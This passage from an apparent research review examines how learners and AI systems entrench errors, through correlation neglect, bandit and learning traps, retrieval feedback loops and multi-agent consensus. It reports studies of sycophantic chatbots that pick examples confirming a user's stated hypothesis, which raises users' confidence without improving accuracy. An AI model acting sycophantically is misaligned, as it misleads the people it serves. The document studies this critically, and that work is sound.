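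Letting the learner estimate how reliable visitors are does not settle the year, because two explanations then fit the pages perfectly. Either the year is 1913 and visitors are right 40% of the time, or the year is 1931 and they are right 60% of the time. Both have a divergence of 0, so reading more pages does not help the learner choose between them. If the learner initially considered 60% reliability nine times as plausible as 40%, it ends up 90% confident in 1931 however many pages it reads. Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides cite a related result that even a vanishing amount of uncertainty about how to read evidence can stop beliefs from ever fully agreeing.

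### Choosing sources by their record

So far the learner could not choose what it read. Now suppose it can consult either of two sources, one right 80% of the time and the other 60%, and it learns after each use whether the source was right. It tries each once, then always uses the one with the better record.

There is a 12% chance (0.2 × 0.6) that the better source is wrong on its first trial and the worse one is right. The better source's record is then 0 out of 1. The worse source's record can fall but never reaches 0, because it already includes a success. The learner therefore never returns to the better source.

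Other sequences end the same way. In one, both sources are right on the first trial, which has probability 48%. If the learner then uses the better source and it fails (20%), that source's record falls to 1/2 and the learner switches to the worse one. A source that is right 60% of the time, starting from 1 out of 1, keeps a record of at least 1/2 forever with probability 1 − (0.4/0.6)² = 5/9. If the learner keeps its current source when records are tied, this sequence adds 5.3 percentage points, for a total of at least 17%.

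More trials at the start reduce the danger but don't remove it. With ten trials each, the better source has a 3.3% chance of getting five or fewer right. The worse source's record tends towards 60%, so it can then stay ahead forever. *Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) proved the first general results on such failures. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) reports that they remain substantially likely even after many initial samples, or if learners are modestly optimistic or pessimistic.

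Economists and statisticians call this a bandit problem, after slot machines with unknown payouts. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, applied it to a seller who does not know how demand depends on price. Even if the seller follows the best possible policy for total profit, with later profits counting for less, it may never learn the truth about demand. More generally, Francetich and Kreps (2023), in *Choosing a Good Toolkit II*, note that if the options are independent and later rewards count for less, there is always some chance that the best policy settles on a worse option. Testing means giving up some reward now, and at some point the expected benefit is too small to justify it.

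Learning can also stop because the chosen option produces no information. *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010) gives an example in which the probability of a sale at price p is either 1.4 − 0.9p or 0.8 − 0.3p. The two lines cross at p = 1, where both give 50%. A seller who gives the second line a probability of 2/3 and maximises immediate profit charges exactly 1. Neither a sale nor a refusal then changes that probability, so the seller keeps charging 1 without ever becoming confident about which line is true. Harrison and colleagues show that a policy that always stays clear of such uninformative prices identifies the true line exponentially fast.

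A source that would give the same year regardless of which year was right is also uninformative. Consulting it again is harmless if the learner recognises this. But if the learner doesn't, and treats the repeated answers as independent evidence, each one makes it more confident.

Starting beliefs can matter even when the world keeps changing and makes old knowledge outdated. *When and what to learn in a changing world* (2025) describes a case in which a decision-maker with fairly firm initial beliefs gathers information periodically, without ever stopping, while one who starts out uncertain enough never gathers any. Information would be useful to both, but for the uncertain decision-maker it does not justify the initial cost.

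#### Learning traps

Bad luck is not necessary for a learner to stay with worse sources. Liang and Mu (2020), in *Complementary Information and Learning Traps*, model a line of researchers who each choose the one study that reduces current uncertainty the most, and who make every result public. Together they behave like a single short-sighted learner. Liang and Mu illustrate the setting with measurements of dopamine in patients with Parkinson's disease, where sensors may also react to other brain chemicals. If ω is the unknown quantity and b an unknown bias, the researchers can choose among three measurements, each with random noise of variance 1:

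- a sensitive but biased one, 3ω + b + noise
- a calibration study, b + noise
- a weaker unbiased one, ω + noise

One can compare these by how much precision (1 divided by variance) each adds to the estimate of ω. The unbiased measurement adds 1. The biased one adds 9/(1 + v), where v is the variance of the researchers' uncertainty about b. The calibration study adds nothing, because knowing b alone gives no information about ω. If v is greater than 8, the unbiased measurement is the best single choice. It leaves b as uncertain as before, so it is also the best single choice for every later researcher.

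Alternating the first two would be much faster. Subtracting a calibration result from a biased measurement gives 3ω plus noise of variance 2. This adds 4.5 to the precision for every two studies, or 2.25 per study instead of 1. Liang and Mu call the slower choice a learning trap.

If ω is fixed, trapped researchers still find it, only more slowly, so a trap alone does not produce a confident error. If ω drifts, their knowledge goes out of date faster than they can renew it, and the average loss can become arbitrarily large. Slow learning may matter just as much for a search agent that reads a handful of pages and then answers, because the agent stops long before any long-run limit applies.

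Traps don't always arise. Call a set of sources complementary if together they reveal ω and no smaller part of the set does. If there are K unknowns, including ω, and every complementary set has K members, researchers who choose short-sightedly still end up with the best sources, whatever their starting belief. This is because learning ω then requires learning every bias, which also shows them how good the other sources are. The example fails this condition because K is 2 but the unbiased measurement reveals ω by itself, forming a complementary set of one.

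*Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) gives a similar condition for learners that always use the option that currently looks best. They succeed in the long run if the problem is "self-identifiable", which roughly means that prolonged use of a worse option reveals that it is worse. Suppose the learner knows that one source is right 80% of the time and the other 60%, but not which is which. If its current source is right about 60% of the time over a long record, the learner can tell that this is the worse source and switches. Without knowing the two rates, it could not tell from the same record whether the source it abandoned is better.

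### Evidence selected to fit the current answer

The fourth mechanism can occur without bad sources or false documents. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, study a person who tells a chatbot a hypothesis and receives examples in return. Sycophancy is the tendency of language models to agree with what users state or imply. In their model, a sycophantic chatbot draws examples from the distribution the user's hypothesis predicts, and the user takes them for a fair sample of the world.

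Suppose each user in a group gives 1931 a probability of 70% and states a year drawn from that belief, so that 70% state 1931 and 30% state 1913. The chatbot returns a page that gives the stated year with probability 0.7 and the other year with probability 0.3. Then 58% of users receive a page with 1931 and, by Bayes' rule, raise their probability for 1931 to 84.5%. The other 42% receive a page with 1913 and lower theirs to 50%. The average is still 0.58 × 0.845 + 0.42 × 0.5 = 0.70.

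Batista and Griffiths prove this for any set of hypotheses. The probability of receiving a given example, averaged over the hypotheses users might state, equals the probability that a user assigns to it under their current belief. The two probabilities cancel in Bayes' rule, so the average belief does not change.

Individual beliefs do change, though. Someone who keeps receiving examples drawn from "1931" becomes surer of 1931, for the same reason that a learner with fair data becomes surer of the truth. In the end, about 70% of the group are nearly certain of 1931 and 30% are nearly certain of 1913. The outcome is purely path-dependent, because each person's first guess determined it and the true year had no influence.

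The users in this model have no confirmation bias and are mistaken only about where the examples come from. A search query can have a similar effect without flattery. Batista and Griffiths cite evidence that people search for phrases such as "caffeine health risks" instead of "caffeine health effects" without noticing that this narrows the results. The agent that searched for "Tarn Street footbridge 1931 opening ceremony" did the same.

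Batista and Griffiths tested the prediction on 557 people with a version of the psychologist Peter Wason's 1960 puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to discover the rule, which was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds they saw a sequence, stated a hypothesis and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. After the first round the sequences came from GPT-5.1, which the researchers instructed differently in each of five conditions. A participant who guessed "increases by 2" might next see 8-10-12 in the confirming condition and 2-8-14 in the disconfirming one.

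| Condition | Found the rule | Mean change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Sequences that contradict the hypothesis | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Sequences that fit the hypothesis | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

In the fifth condition, the chatbot praised participants' thinking but had no instructions about the sequences, and 11.8% of participants found the rule. The sequences in the confirming condition were all true examples of the rule, but they misled participants because they left out the cases in which participants' guesses and the rule differ.

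The evidence on confidence is stronger than the evidence on discovery. Even among people who never found the rule, confidence rose by 10.5 points with confirming sequences and fell by 15.8 with disconfirming ones. The difference in discovery rates, 8.4% versus 14.1%, was not statistically significant. The much larger difference between the random condition and the uninstructed chatbot was significant, but it came from an exploratory analysis. Dropout was also uneven, as 16.1% of people in the random condition gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% in the confirming condition.

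The task took about five minutes and the stakes were low, so its results may not hold for medical or political beliefs. The learners were people, and a language model that reads documents retrieved using its own hypothesis may weigh them differently than a person would.

### When one correction is enough

All four mechanisms can leave a learner with most of its probability on the wrong answer. Whether a single good document can then change the answer depends on how much probability the wrong answer has. Corielli (2026), in *The Need for an External Observer*, derives the condition for such a change from a small model of text prediction. In the model, a sequence of zeros and ones comes either from a process that strictly alternates or from a fair coin, which can also alternate for a while by chance. After the coin produces such a run, a perfect statistical predictor might give the alternating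 process a weight of 0.9. It then predicts another alternation with a probability of 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 95%, although the true probability is 50%.

The prediction is correct given the text the predictor has seen, so the predictor's confidence cannot reveal the problem. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, does not help either, because it lowers confidence just as much when the sequence really does alternate.

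What can help is an outside signal, such as a retrieved document or the output of a tool. Let w be the weight on the wrong hypothesis, and let the signal be right with probability g whichever hypothesis is true. If the signal contradicts the wrong hypothesis, Bayes' rule gives that hypothesis a new weight of

w′ = (1 − g)w / [(1 − g)w + g(1 − w)].

This is below 1/2 exactly when (1 − g)w < g(1 − w), which simplifies to g > w. A single correction therefore reverses the odds only if its reliability exceeds the learner's confidence.

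Suppose the engineer's page about the bridge is 80% reliable. A learner that counted the press release once gives 1931 a probability of 70%, and the engineer's page lowers that to 37%. A learner that counted five copies separately starts at 98.6%, and the same page lowers that only to 94.5%. Reversing this learner's odds of 69 to 1 in favour of 1931 would take four independent pages of that quality, because three would reduce the odds only by a factor of 4³ = 64.

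A signal can reverse the odds without removing the error. In the first case, 1931 still has a weight of 37%, and only a perfectly reliable signal would reduce it to zero. The derivation assumes that the learner knows how reliable the signal is and that the signal's errors are independent of the earlier evidence. Corielli adds that a model must have learned in training how to use such signals, since otherwise the right document can be in its input and have no effect. The paper reports no measurements, so it does not show how closely actual models follow the rule.

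The threshold also affects whether a learner looks for corrections at all. Suppose the learner values a document only for its chance of changing the answer. When w is 0.986, a single 80% page cannot change the answer, although four together could, so a learner that considers one page at a time finds no value in the next page and stops searching.

*All Substitution Is Local* (2026) finds the same structure in Liang and Mu's traps. As long as no single source can move the learner's belief past the point where its decision changes, the sources complement one another and each looks barely worth consulting. The paper also cites a 2019 result by Che and Mierendorff that even a learner following an optimal policy shifts from diverse sources to concentrated attention as it becomes more certain. Narrow reading late in a search can therefore be sensible if the learner's confidence is justified, but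 correlation neglect makes the shift happen too early.

### What additional sources can repair

Only evidence from a second origin, or a correct discount for shared origin, brings a learner's confidence into line with its accuracy. More variety in wording or publisher does not fix correlation neglect.

The worn foundation stone is the only case where variety can directly correct the error, but the variety has to be in the kind of evidence. Pages by more visitors would only raise confidence in 1931, even though each visitor made a separate observation. The council's building records err for different reasons, but adding them would not be enough by itself. After 50 visitors' pages, the weight on 1931 is 0.9998, and no realistic record is more reliable than that. The learner also has to allow for the possibility that the visitors' mistakes have a common cause.

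A learner that has settled on the worse of two sources already has access to the better one. It needs to explore, which means occasionally using a source that does not currently look best. Adding a third source would change nothing if the learner never revisits its list of sources.

When someone selects evidence to fit the current answer, the documents must instead be chosen without regard to that answer, as the random sequences were in Batista and Griffiths' experiment. A search for pages about the bridge's 1931 opening could return many different kinds of pages that all give 1931. Variety would help here only if some of the pages gave a different year.

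Adding a source can slow learning. In Liang and Mu's example, researchers who have only the biased measurement and the calibration study must use both, and they learn at the best possible rate of 2.25. Adding the unbiased measurement creates the trap and can reduce the rate to 1. If the added measurement has the same bias as the first, there is no trap, because researchers cannot learn ω without also learning the bias.

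Making every measurement more precise does not reliably help either. Liang and Mu show that any set of sources that could trap researchers before can still trap them from some starting beliefs. Letting researchers choose several measurements together avoids the trap if the batches are large enough. In this example, batches of two are enough. Two unbiased measurements add a precision of 2, whereas a biased measurement and its calibration add at least 4.5, so even a short-sighted researcher chooses the second pair.

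## Theory and simulation: systems that learn from their own influence

The learner in the previous section read documents that other people had written. A deployed system in a feedback loop also reads documents it has influenced. For example, its answer "1931" can become a sixth copy of the mistake.

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, study a similar loop between language models and their users. Developers train models on what people write, the models influence what people believe, and developers then train new models on what those people write. Qiu and colleagues hypothesise that this loop eventually makes a population converge on false beliefs that are hard to change with contrary evidence. They examine the hypothesis with a mathematical model, a simulation and an analysis of real ChatGPT conversations.

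### How trust becomes false precision

In the mathematical model, N agents estimate an unknown number, such as the length of the Tarn Street footbridge. Each agent takes one measurement per round, with variance σ² and independent error. It keeps two estimates. Its private estimate is the average of its own measurements and has a precision of p = t/σ² after t rounds. Its aggregate estimate also includes what other agents report, and is the only one the others can see.

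The trust matrix W, a table of weights, determines how much each report counts. The entry wᵢⱼ is 0 if agent i ignores agent j, 1 if i accepts j's stated precision in full, and something in between if i discounts it. An entry above 1 means that i treats j's estimate as more precise than j claims. If μ̂ᵢ is agent i's private mean, ν̂ᵢ its aggregate mean and qᵢ its aggregate precision, the updating equations are

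qᵢ(t+1) = pᵢ(t+1) + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ qⱼ(t)

qᵢ(t+1) · ν̂ᵢ(t+1) = pᵢ(t+1) · μ̂ᵢ(t+1) + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ qⱼ(t) · ν̂ⱼ(t).

The first equation adds the precisions, and the second averages the means using those precisions as weights. Both would be correct if the reports were independent. But agent j's report may already include what agent i reported earlier, in which case i counts its own measurements again, a form of correlation neglect.

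The spectral radius of W, which is the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, determines whether the double counting fades or grows. It is roughly the factor by which inherited precision multiplies each round in the long run. Suppose that one AI exchanges reports with N − 1 users who never talk to each other. The AI gives each user's report a weight of λ₁, and each user gives the AI's report a weight of λ₂. Precision takes two rounds to travel from the users to the AI and back, and is multiplied by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ on the way. The spectral radius is the square root of that product, so it equals 1 when

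(N − 1) · λ₁ · λ₂ = 1.

Qiu and colleagues prove that if the spectral radius is greater than 1, at least one agent's aggregate mean has zero probability of converging to the truth. With one AI and its users, this applies to every agent. If the radius is below 1, every agent's aggregate mean converges to the truth with probability 1. The printed theorem uses the symbol for the private mean here, but the proof is about the aggregate mean. The private mean always converges to the truth because it is an average of independent measurements.

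The threshold can be low. With 100 users, both weights only have to exceed 0.1, though Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows. The result also depends on the AI adding up its users' precision. If it instead gave each user a weight of 1/(N − 1), the product would equal λ₂, and lock-in would require users to treat the AI's estimate as more precise than stated.

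### One agent that rereads its own conclusion

A single agent is enough to show the mechanism. The figures below come from applying the paper's equations to a case that Qiu and colleagues do not report. Suppose an agent measures the bridge repeatedly, with a standard error of 1 metre, and each time also rereads its previous conclusion as if it came from another source, with weight w = 1.1.

As measurements accumulate, the sth measurement's share of the estimate approaches (w − 1)/wˢ. The first measurement contributes 9.1%, the second 8.3%, the third 7.5%, and the hundredth less than 0.001%. The effective number of measurements is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares, which simplifies to (w + 1)/(w − 1), or 21. However many measurements the agent takes, its estimate is never more precise than an equally weighted average of about 21 measurements.

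The precision that the agent claims has no such limit. This table compares the two after 100 measurements:

| Weight on the previous conclusion | Measurements the estimate is worth | Measurements the agent claims |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.9 | 96 | 910 |
| 1.0 | 75 | 5,050 |
| 1.1 | 21 | 1.5 million |

In the last row, the typical error is about 22 centimetres, but the claimed precision implies an error of 0.8 millimetres. The agent becomes overconfident well before the threshold. With a weight of 0.9, its estimate is nearly as good as it could be and still converges to the truth, but it claims more than nine times the evidence it has.

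The agent's private average stays accurate throughout. If the agent stopped rereading its conclusion after round 100, its next estimate would be the plain average of 101 measurements. In this model, an agent that has kept its measurements therefore stays locked in only while it trusts its earlier conclusion. A search agent that stored "opened 1931" without the pages it came from could not recover in this way.

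An estimate that never reaches the truth may still be close to it. With 100 users, one AI that has no measurements of its own, and both trust weights set to 0.11, the spectral radius is 1.1. The group's estimate then settles at a value that contains as much information as about 21 rounds of everyone's measurements, or roughly 2,100 measurements in total. This estimate is excellent if the measurements are independent, but it would contain only one measurement's worth of information if all 100 users had copied the length from the same tourist brochure.

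### Simulated users and real conversations

In the simulation, GPT-4.1-Nano, a small language model, played 100 agents and the authority they consulted. Each agent began with an opinion taken from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView on one of four topics, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. The authority received the group's opinions and stated one of its own. The agents then updated their own opinions, and GPT-4.1 placed every opinion on a scale from 0 to 1.

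Opinions on all four topics converged near one end of the scale, around 0.1 or 0.9. For example, the average opinion on Ruth Bader Ginsburg's decision not to retire from the US Supreme Court started at about 0.5 and ended at about 0.9 after 200 rounds. Qiu and colleagues report the same pattern in eight runs with different topics and starting opinions.

The instructions probably contributed to this. They described the authority to the agents as having expertise, required an unambiguous stance in fewer than ten words, and ruled out answers such as "it's a complex issue". The authority had to choose one of the existing opinions. The agents received no new evidence during the run, so the simulation could not test whether evidence would change any opinions. It also could not show convergence on a false belief, because the topics have no agreed right answer.

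The analysis of real conversations used WildChat, a dataset from a website that offered free access to ChatGPT models. It contains 837,989 conversations with 167,062 users over about a year. Qiu and colleagues extracted some 5.4 million concepts from the conversations and arranged them in a tree, with specific concepts at the ends of the branches. To measure the diversity of a set of concepts, they compared the size of the whole tree, |T|, with the size of the smallest branch that contains two randomly drawn concepts u and v, |Tᵤᵥ|:

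D = 1 − log E[ |T| / |Tᵤᵥ| ] / log |T|.

D is 1 if every pair of concepts meets only at the root of the tree, and 0 if all the concepts are identical. The main analysis covered users' messages and only the 2.5% of concepts most related to morality, politics or religion.

On these value-laden concepts, diversity fell over time in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in conversations with GPT-3.5-turbo, and both trends were statistically significant. When Qiu and colleagues included all concepts, diversity fell for both models.

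They also tested whether the trend changed direction when the website switched to a new version of a model. With the main measure, it turned downward at all three switches they had data for. With another measure, based on topic entropy, it turned upward at one of them, though not significantly. They then followed the most active 1% of users, controlling for identity, time and language, among other things. All six versions of that analysis linked updates to lower diversity, but only two were significant. In an exploratory analysis, diversity rose with use among less active users, perhaps because those who found the chatbot less useful had stopped using it, or because new users were finding more uses for it.

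Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they don't know why diversity dropped after updates. A new model version has different abilities, which could change what people ask even without a feedback loop through the training data. The website's conversations may never have entered that data. A falling D means that people mention a narrower range of concepts, which doesn't show that anyone's beliefs became more confident or less accurate.

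### Speed of retraining and one model for everyone

Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, model a similar loop without any claimed precision. Each person receives one piece of private information at the start and nothing afterwards. In every round, people average the beliefs of those around them with the AI's latest output. The AI updates its output a according to

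a(t+1) = κ · a(t) + (1 − κ) · m(t),

where m(t) is a weighted average of people's current beliefs. A low κ means fast retraining. Because all the weights add up to 1, nothing can grow without limit, and everyone ends up with the same belief, which is a weighted average of the original information. What can go wrong is that some people's information gets too much weight.

Suppose the majority group is twice as large as the minority, and people are ten times as likely to have a link to someone in their own group as to someone in the other. All the private information is equally good, so the majority's should have 67% of the weight. Without an AI it ends up with 78%. Now add an AI whose training data represents the two groups exactly in proportion. The table shows the majority's final weight, as a calculation from Acemoglu and colleagues' general formula:

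| Reliance on the AI | Fast retraining (κ = 0.1) | Slow retraining (κ = 0.95) |
|---|---|---|
| Majority 90%, minority 10% | 55% | 65% |
| Majority 10%, minority 90% | 83% | 71% |

The fast AI moves the result away from 78% in opposite directions in the two cases, and both changes make it worse, though the first only slightly. The slow AI improves the result in both cases. Acemoglu and colleagues prove a general version for two groups. They look for training weights that improve on having no AI for every level of segregation in a given range and every pattern of reliance. Essentially no such weights exist above a certain speed of retraining, but a range of them exists below it.

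Slow retraining helps because the AI's output stays close to the average of the information that existed before the groups influenced each other. This advantage depends on the assumption that nobody learns anything new after the start. If the truth changed or better evidence arrived, a slow model would be out of date.

The scope of the training data also affects learning. In an extension with two topics, each group has first-hand information about only one. A local aggregator is trained only on the beliefs of the group that knows its topic, and that group relies on it more than the other group does. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that having two such aggregators improves learning on both topics compared with having none. Replacing them with one global model that uses the same training weights for every topic worsens learning on at least one topic. The local design depends on correctly identifying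 who has first-hand information, which for web documents requires tracing their origins.

Bos and Bosi (2026), in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, ask a different question, namely whether errors die out or grow. In their model, people pass on errors that a platform may amplify by a factor α. A share μ of what they read comes from AI, and checking removes a share δ of errors each round. The AI retrains partly on the average error in society. Before any filtering of AI content, their equations imply that errors die out exactly when

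(1 − δ) · [(1 − μ)α + μ] < 1.

This form of the condition is a calculation from their basic set-up. It omits the speed of retraining, which affects how quickly errors grow or fade but not whether they grow. With α = 1.6, half of all reading coming from AI and 20% of errors caught, the left side is 1.04, and errors grow. Catching 25% lowers it to 0.975, and errors fade. If α is 1 or less, any amount of checking is enough to stop errors from growing, so in this set-up retraining can cause runaway error only if the network amplifies what it passes on.

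### Tipping points in groups of models

The loop can also occur among language models that read each other's answers. In *One Axis, No Brake* (Hu, 2026), groups of 6 to 24 agents answered multiple-choice questions, then revised their answers three times after being told how many peers had chosen each option. Groups usually ended with the right answer if most agents started with it, but when most started wrong, the final consensus was right at most 32% of the time on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and at most 36% on a set of science questions.

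Hu explains the turning point with a mean-field model, in which infinitely many agents all respond to the state of the group as a whole. Let p be the share of agents with the right answer and c the share of wrong agents who agree on the same wrong answer. Let r be the confidence of wrong agents divided by that of right ones. The right answer gains ground if p > r · c · (1 − p), so the tipping point is

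p* = cr / (1 + cr).

Hu measured averages of about 0.61 for c and 0.95 for r, which put the tipping point at about 0.37. A group can therefore recover even when fewer than half its agents are right, because the wrong ones are split among different answers. The tipping point would be 0.5 if all the wrong agents chose the same answer with equal confidence, and about 0.23 if only 30% did.

The predicted value is close to the turning point in the experiments, although Hu did not fit it to those results. But showing or hiding the peers' confidence did not change the outcome, so the experiments do not support the role the formula gives to r. Hu calls the model illustrative.

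On TruthfulQA, even groups of three different models did worse than their best member alone, answering correctly 60% to 66% of the time compared with 71% to 77%. This doesn't show that mixing models does harm. The fairer comparison is with a group of copies of one typical model, since an operator may not know in advance which member is best.

Variety among the answers did help. In a separate test, each model first answered alone and then saw answers from a panel of peers that disagreed with it. Models abandoned a right answer about 2.2 times as often when the panel was unanimous and wrong as when it was mixed. Kohli and Hossain and colleagues found that models from different developers often make the same mistakes, so using them does not guarantee such variety.

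A group can filter out harmful revisions and keep helpful ones only as well as the model can recognise its own correct answers, because a revision is harmful exactly when the original answer was right. Hu scored this ability in six model families on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the scores ranged from 0.64 to 0.89. In an extended version of the mean-field model, a filter with a score of 0.89 still left 41% of the hardest questions with a wrong consensus. Reducing that to 5% required a score of about 0.96.

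The agents were mostly small open models, and they saw only their peers' votes, without arguments or documents. Hu expects groups to do better when a member can add outside information, for instance by searching. Any improvement depends on whether the documents it finds really come from outside the group.

### Searching a collection that contains one's own answers

Early research on machine-written text as input studied its use in training. A model trained on the output of earlier models loses the rare cases first and can eventually produce much less varied text, which researchers call model collapse. *Information Retrieval in the Age of Generative AI* (2025) mentions later work suggesting that the collapse does not happen if the original data stays in the training set alongside the generated text.

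Retrieval can create such a loop without any retraining. *Spiral of Silence* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) was an early case study of this in question answering. Its title refers to a theory of public opinion in which people who believe they are in the minority stop speaking up. The newer tests use more recent models and measure what reaches the generator.

Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, started with ten web pages for each of 1,000 questions. A small language model then wrote 20 more pages per question by combining the originals into articles in the style of content farms, websites that mass-produce pages to attract search traffic. Yu and colleagues added these articles one at a time. The results were similar for a traditional ranking method based on shared words and for a ranking by a language model:

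| Synthetic share of the collection | Synthetic share of the top ten, word-based ranking | Synthetic share of the top ten, language-model ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 43% | 45% |
| 50% | 68% | 76% |
| 67% | 81% | 80% |

The accuracy of the answers hardly changed, going from 68.2% to 67.7% with the word-based ranking and from 68.4% to 70.2% with the language model. One reason is that the synthetic articles were correct more often than the pages they drew on, 67% compared with 52%. Combining several sources had evidently removed some errors, which works against entrenched mistakes.

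Yu and colleagues measured the share of machine-written pages, though they describe the result as a collapse in source diversity. The 20 articles added no new origins because they drew on the same ten pages. Because the articles came from the original pages and not from the system's own answers, the experiment also had no feedback loop through which a mistake in one round could carry over into the next.

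The study also tested articles in which a model had replaced facts with plausible errors. The language-model ranking kept almost all of these articles out of the top ten. With the word-based ranking, they made up as much as 24% of the top ten, but the generator rarely cited them, and accuracy fell only from 68% to 66%.

*RAG Collapse* (Druck and Smith, 2026) simulated a model whose answers fed back into its sources. The model answered a question ten times from a set of web pages, then expanded one or more of its answers into articles, which became sources for the next round. In 79.6% of 1,528 simulations, covering 1,019 questions and three model families, the model eventually gave essentially the same answer every time. This did not happen in control runs without self-written articles.

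One question was who the best Twitch streamers are. At first, xQc appeared in half of the ten answers and Squeezie in two. In each of the next five rounds, one self-written article replaced an original source. After that, every streamer appeared in either all ten answers or none. xQc was in all of them, while Ninja, whom the early answers had often mentioned, had disappeared. When Druck and Smith repeated the simulation nine times, different streamers survived each time even though every run began with the same sources, so the final answer was path-dependent.

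Chance alone can produce this kind of result. Suppose that in each round ten new articles replace the old ones, and each includes or omits xQc to match one old article drawn at random. Averaged over many runs, xQc would remain in half the articles, but in any single run the number would eventually drift to zero or ten. This resembles Batista and Griffiths' result, in which the average belief stayed the same while individuals moved to opposite extremes.

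Such drift is slow, however. The chance that two randomly drawn articles differ on xQc would fall by only a tenth per round, leaving 59% of its initial value after five rounds. It would fall even more slowly if only one article were replaced per round. Something else must have sped up the collapse in the Twitch example. Druck and Smith attribute it to models favouring their own writing. They found that models cited self-written articles more often than the original sources, including AI-written ones, even after controlling for quality. A language model rated the quality, so this control depends on how accurate its ratings were. The collapse may also have been faster because a model summarising ten sources tends to keep the names that most of them mention.

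Several assumptions favoured collapse. In two of the three types of simulation, the model always received the self-written articles. In the third, those articles had to compete with the original pages in a search. No new material came from outside the loop. Druck and Smith justify this by the low cost of AI-generated text, which they expect to make up a growing share of the web. They work for Graphite Growth, whose prompt-tracking tool supplied some of the questions.

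They also excluded factual questions because the answers to those should all agree, so their experiment shows that variety was lost, not that an error became entrenched. For the footbridge, a test of entrenchment would start with a wrong date, turn the system's answers into new pages, and count how many independent corrections it took to reverse the answer. Neither Yu and colleagues nor Druck and Smith ran such a test.

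Keeping the original documents may protect retrieval less than it protects training. A model in training can learn from everything in the dataset, but a generator receives only the top few results. Yu and colleagues kept all ten original pages for each question. By the last round, those pages still made up a third of the collection but only about two of the top ten results.

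## Experiments with fixed documents: repetition against independent support

Researchers can study how a model weighs evidence by leaving out the search component and giving the model a fixed set of documents. If five copies of the press release about the Tarn Street footbridge lead to a different answer than one copy does, the extra copies must have caused the difference.

Four experiments of this kind from 2026 produced seemingly conflicting results about repetition. Repeating a document strongly shifted the models' answers in two of them but made almost no difference in the other two.

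### Paraphrases that flip an answer

Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, built GroupQA, a set of 1,635 contested yes/no questions with 15,058 documents. GPT-4o wrote the questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory. Naphade searched Google for a positive and a negative statement of each question, used two other models to label each page as supporting yes or no, and then kept only the most relevant paragraph from each page. A question has about nine paragraphs on average, split almost evenly between the two sides. The paragraphs come without web addresses, dates or publishers' names.

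For the main test, Naphade recorded each model's answers to 200 questions without documents. For each question, the model then received up to ten documents that all opposed its answer, either distinct documents from the web or GPT-4o's paraphrases of a single one.

| Model | Answers flipped by distinct documents | Answers flipped by paraphrases | Mean documents to flip, distinct | Mean documents to flip, paraphrases |
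|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% | 1.52 | 2.01 |
| Gemini-2.5-FL | 63.7% | 75.6% | 1.44 | 2.24 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.9% | 69.8% | 1.27 | 1.67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% | 1.34 | 1.95 |

Paraphrases flipped more answers than distinct documents did, but needed more documents on average. This is possible because the mean number of documents needed excludes questions whose answers never flipped. For example, suppose that across 100 questions put to Llama-3.1-70B, paraphrases flipped the same 62.9 answers as distinct documents, just as quickly, plus 6.9 more. The mean would rise from 1.27 to 1.67 if the additional flips took about 5.3 documents each. In fact, paraphrases were also slower at the start. They flipped fewer of this model's answers than distinct documents did when the set contained one or two documents, but overtook them as the set grew.

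Naphade concludes that models mistake repetition for consensus, but the comparison has several weaknesses. GPT-4o wrote all the paraphrases, whereas the distinct paragraphs came from the web, and Druck and Smith found that models favour their own writing. Paraphrasing each distinct document once would have separated the effect of repetition from that of machine authorship. The average question also has fewer than five paragraphs on each side, so the comparison can run out of distinct documents but not paraphrases, and Naphade does not report how it dealt with this. With 200 questions, each flip rate has a margin of error of about 7 points, and the paper gives no significance test for the differences.

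Distinct documents are also not necessarily independent. Ten web pages about caffeine and memory may all rely on one laboratory study, and Naphade did not trace where their claims came from. The experiment therefore compares two sets of documents that differ in variety, and the number of independent sources behind one set is unknown.

Models changed their answers much less often when the documents disagreed. Given a question's full set of documents, which included both sides, they changed between 10.4% and 21.5% of their answers. In another test, models started with one paragraph for each side before receiving more. Paraphrases then had much less influence, and distinct documents influenced Llama-3.1-70B more than paraphrases did, though some smaller models still responded more to paraphrases. Order had a modest effect, as Llama-3.1-70B was 3.5% more likely to keep its original answer when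 the paragraph supporting it came first.

Naphade asked Llama-3.1-70B which document would change its answer most if removed, then removed each document in turn to check. The model named the right one on only 26% of questions. Asking it for step-by-step reasoning barely changed the probabilities of its answers.

#### Do larger models resist evidence?

Naphade also reports that larger models are harder to move. The measure is plasticity, the average absolute change in the probability of "yes" when the model receives the documents. The paper gives 0.0074 for Llama-3.1-70B and 0.075 for DeepSeek-R1-8B, a tenfold difference. But those values do not fit the curve in the same paper, which Naphade fitted to ten Llama and Qwen models with x billion parameters:

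plasticity = 0.180 · x^(−0.097).

The curve gives a plasticity of about 0.119 for a model with 70 billion parameters and 0.147 for one with 8 billion, so the larger model's plasticity is about 19% lower, not 90%.

The stated values are close to the change in the average probability of "yes", which rose by 0.007 for the larger model (from 0.681 to 0.688) and by 0.078 for the smaller one (from 0.551 to 0.629). This change differs from plasticity because increases and decreases cancel in an average. If half the probabilities rose by 0.2 and half fell by 0.2, the average would not change, but plasticity would be 0.2.

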